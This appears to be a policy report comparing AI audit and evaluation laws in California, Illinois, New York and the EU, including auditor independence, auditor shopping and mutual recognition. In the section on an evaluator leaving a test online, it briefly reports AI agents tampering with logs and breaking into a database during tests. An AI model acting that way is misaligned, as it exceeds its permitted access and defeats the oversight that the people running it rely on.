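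AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, and requires the auditor to keep its records for ten years. It does not give the auditor a right to access. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

Two features weaken the common standard. First, the final law forbids job talks only while a person is working on the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months afterward. Second, licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them, so two firms doing the same audit could answer to different authorities.

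The second law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a further status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish how auditors can apply, the criteria for choosing them and the procedure for suspending them. It must consider whether an IVO has enough technical staff and is free from the client's control. An IVO can charge market rates but cannot accept payment that depends on its findings.

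The law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An early version offered a strong incentive to do so by giving developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over harm those models caused. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. This is probably an improvement, since a certificate that protected developers from lawsuits would have been most valuable when it came from an undemanding certifier. A later draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced audit standards, but the legislature dropped the commission too.

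Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group's recommendations were due in November. They do not appear to have been public by early December.

### Disclosure in New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers of the same size as the Illinois act does and has the same maximum fines. Each developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

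The original bill went further than the final law and required a third party to review the safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it and can issue further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those rules could add detail about evaluators.

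### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, try to break their safeguards and reduce the risks they find, but developers can do this work themselves. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The requirement to use outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires external evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. It also calls for access to model versions with few safeguards.

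A developer is exempt from using external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exemption could matter a good deal because the field is so small.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the EU AI Act. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

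Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the maximum Illinois fine for a repeat violation.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois | New York | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use outsiders | Nobody | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody, but developers disclose evaluators' role | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
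| Who qualifies | Registered auditors with the necessary skills | Auditors the state designates | Firms with competence in auditing and frontier safety | No rule | Evaluators with expertise, experience and adequate security |
| Independence | No relationship likely to impair judgement; no review of own work | Free from client's control; pay cannot depend on result | No financial interest in each other; pay cannot depend on result | No rule | Independent of the developer |
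| Access | No right, but the report discloses gaps | No right | All materials reasonably necessary | No right | Adequate time, information and model access |
| Who checks the auditor | State agency, or accountancy board for accountants | State agency | No dedicated body | Nobody | Developer applies the Code's criteria; the Commission supervises the developer |
| Penalty | Auditor's removal from the registry | Auditor's loss of IVO status | Developer pays up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer pays up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer pays up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
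| Date | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines a year later |

### Voluntary agreements and federal bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face criticism but no fine.

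Government testers also depend on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to major models before and after release. UK AISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. A developer that refused to provide a model would break no law, although it might damage a useful relationship. One advantage over a commercial audit is that taxpayers fund the evaluator.

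Congress could replace some of this with binding rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law and has support from both parties, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, who called for a committee vote in September, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A discussion draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This licensing system would come closest to a single American authority for auditors. Neither proposal was law by early December.

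### If an evaluator leaves a test online

Even if all these laws had been fully in force when Irregular's test machines were mistakenly connected to the internet, the duties and fines in Illinois and New York would not have applied to Irregular, because it does not train frontier models.

The two laws could have applied to the contractor's clients. A developer whose framework promised to verify each evaluator's isolation could have been fined for failing to do so. In Illinois, an auditor also has to assess whether senior staff have the power to make contractors follow the framework. But a developer whose framework didn't cover test environments would probably have broken neither law.

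The developers might not have had to report the incidents. In both states, a reportable "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The break-ins at Irregular caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack, so that case might have qualified. The definition excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

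European rules would probably have required more. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model, including cyberattacks. But the developer would have had to file the report and pay any fine for a failure.

California could act against an evaluator directly under its laws, because cybersecurity lapses are among the grounds the agency must consider for suspending an IVO. But Irregular mostly measures what models can do, while a covered audit examines a company's controls. Neither law would have applied to Irregular unless it had sought IVO status or run the test as part of a covered audit. METR is more likely to need to register, because reviewing whether a developer follows its published framework could count as a covered audit, even if METR did it for free.

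Most of these rules don't cover government evaluators. The Illinois definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies, so CAISI could not count as a developer under that law even if it made the same mistake.

### If a host weakens the safeguards

Hosts are mostly exempt too. A company that only hosts or deploys other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois definition also depends on who trains the model.

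One clause looks broader because it lets both states penalise "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But only large developers have to file the statement, so a court would probably not apply the penalty to an ordinary host. Even if it did, the penalty would be for failing to file, and a host that filed could still run the model without a classifier.

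The developer might be responsible instead. Anthropic promises that its policies for covered models apply on every platform. If its framework included that promise and AWS ran an outdated classifier, Illinois could fine Anthropic for failing to follow the framework. The engrossed bill excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but its rule on following the framework has no such exception. So Anthropic would have a strong reason to seek the right to inspect Bedrock.

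These laws do almost nothing for an open-weight model on an independent host. The developer may have no contract with the host, and training the model may have used too little computing power to reach the threshold.

The EU rules also focus on the developer, which has to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. A host that retrained a model extensively could become a provider with duties of its own, but removing an external filter or rounding the weights would usually not make it one. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code as developers of their own models, so signing does not commit them to apply it to every model they resell.

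The table summarises both cases. A dash marks an unknown.

| Instrument | Evaluator leaves a test online | Host weakens the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Directly, if the test is part of a covered audit | Not at all |
| California SB 813 | Directly, if the evaluator is an IVO | Not at all |
| Illinois and New York | Only through the developer | Only through the developer |
| EU Act and Code | Only through the developer | Usually only through the developer |
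| White House Accord and agreements with government testers | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act | — | — |

### Lawsuits and investigations

A contractor not covered by these laws could still be liable under ordinary law. The company whose database an AI model broke into during Irregular's tests could sue Irregular, the developer or both for negligence. It would need to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. Prosecution would be harder, because the main federal hacking law requires intentional access and Irregular did not intend its machines to be online.

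Neither the Illinois nor the New York act gives victims a new right to sue. The New York act also leaves a developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm. That is fair if the contractor was at fault, but it could leave a victim with a claim against a small firm that cannot pay. Requiring evaluators to carry insurance would help, though insurers might charge more to cover the riskiest tests than small firms can afford.

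Consumer protection law may be more useful against hosts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, whether or not they train models. If a host advertised the developer's full safeguards but ran the model without them, the FTC could pursue the host. It would have a weaker case if the host had promised nothing. The FTC has much less power over most nonprofits, and several evaluators are nonprofits.

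The FTC is investigating the AI industry, and California has sued OpenAI. As of early December, neither appears to have produced a public finding on the duties of evaluators or hosts.

### The case for one rule

Uniform rules would save scarce expert time as well as money. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months. If five jurisdictions each required a separate audit of that size, auditing one developer would take 120 person-months, or ten people for a year. METR has only 25 technical staff. They would spend much of their time answering similar questions for different governments, and some models would go unexamined, which would matter more than the extra expense to a large developer.

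A single rule would also make results easier to compare. American states already have nearly the same rules on what developers must publish. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the states require nearly the same paperwork but only Illinois requires an audit.

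The strongest argument for letting rules vary is that nobody knows yet which kind of audit works. Illinois could add its audit requirement because no federal law had set a weaker standard for every state. Other states can copy the requirement if the audits find serious problems, and if the audits produce only paperwork, the mistake will be limited to one state's law. Making state laws more alike can also lower a standard. New York's original bill required an outside review, but the final version, which is closer to California's, does not.

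Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both California auditor laws, thinks regulation in one place prepares the way for rules elsewhere. O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, but it does not oblige them to accept one another's results.

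### Choosing the easiest auditor or place

If rules vary, developers may look for the weakest. A developer that moves its headquarters to Texas but still serves New York customers remains subject to New York's law, which applies to any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. But a developer could avoid the law by training a dangerous model and using it internally somewhere with no such law, and never selling it in New York.

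A developer that can choose its own auditor is more likely to get a lenient one than if the auditor were picked at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a serious fault and there are five qualified auditors, each with an independent 80% chance of reporting it. An auditor picked at random would miss the fault 20% of the time. But if the developer could sound out all five before hiring, the chance of finding at least one that would miss it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

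Illinois bans paying auditors according to their results, but the engrossed bill does not stop a developer from approaching several auditors before choosing one, or from replacing a strict one the following year. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted they were careful because they wanted companies to give them access again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop for a favourable rating.

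A uniform law would not stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor unless somebody also checked the auditors or assigned them. A cheaper measure would be to make developers disclose which auditors they had approached, when they replaced one, and whether they had disagreed with it. American public companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements. Disclosure would make a company that changed auditors every year look suspicious, though it would not prevent shopping.

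### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own laws but accept one another's audits or auditors. A developer could have one audit in Illinois and use it in California or Europe, and any government could still ask for extra work on a risk it cared about.

Illinois can let a developer comply through a federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York can do the same, but only for incident reports. California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept similar audits where practicable, as long as they meet the state's requirements. The Illinois approach is the most protective because a federal law without audits could not replace the state's requirements.

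A wider system would need several further agreements:

- **The same core questions.** An Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, while the EU Code asks for evaluations of the model. Neither can replace the other. A shared audit would have to cover both, with the same facts about access, test conditions and uncertainty.
- **Checks on the authorities.** Each government would need to inspect how the others approve and discipline auditors, as national accreditation bodies already do with one another. Illinois would first need an authority to inspect.
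- **Shared evidence.** Regulators would need the full reports under confidentiality rules. A redacted Illinois report would give Brussels little basis for accepting its conclusion.
- **Shared warnings.** If California suspended an auditor, other governments would need to know within days, along with every client whose audit might be unreliable.
- **A right to refuse.** A government should be able to reject an audit and explain why, without leaving the whole system.

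The agreement would also have to cover the contractors these laws now miss. Governments could recognise inspections of an evaluator's test environments and repeated comparisons of a host's endpoint with the developer's reference copy. A developer could then use the same evidence in several countries, but each contractor would have to let inspectors in.

Mutual recognition could encourage companies to shop for a lenient regulator if governments accepted each other's conclusions too readily, because one approval would open every market. Governments could begin by accepting each other's evidence and letting each regulator judge the risk for itself. Illinois and the European Commission might read the same test records and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, but the evaluator would not have to run the tests twice.
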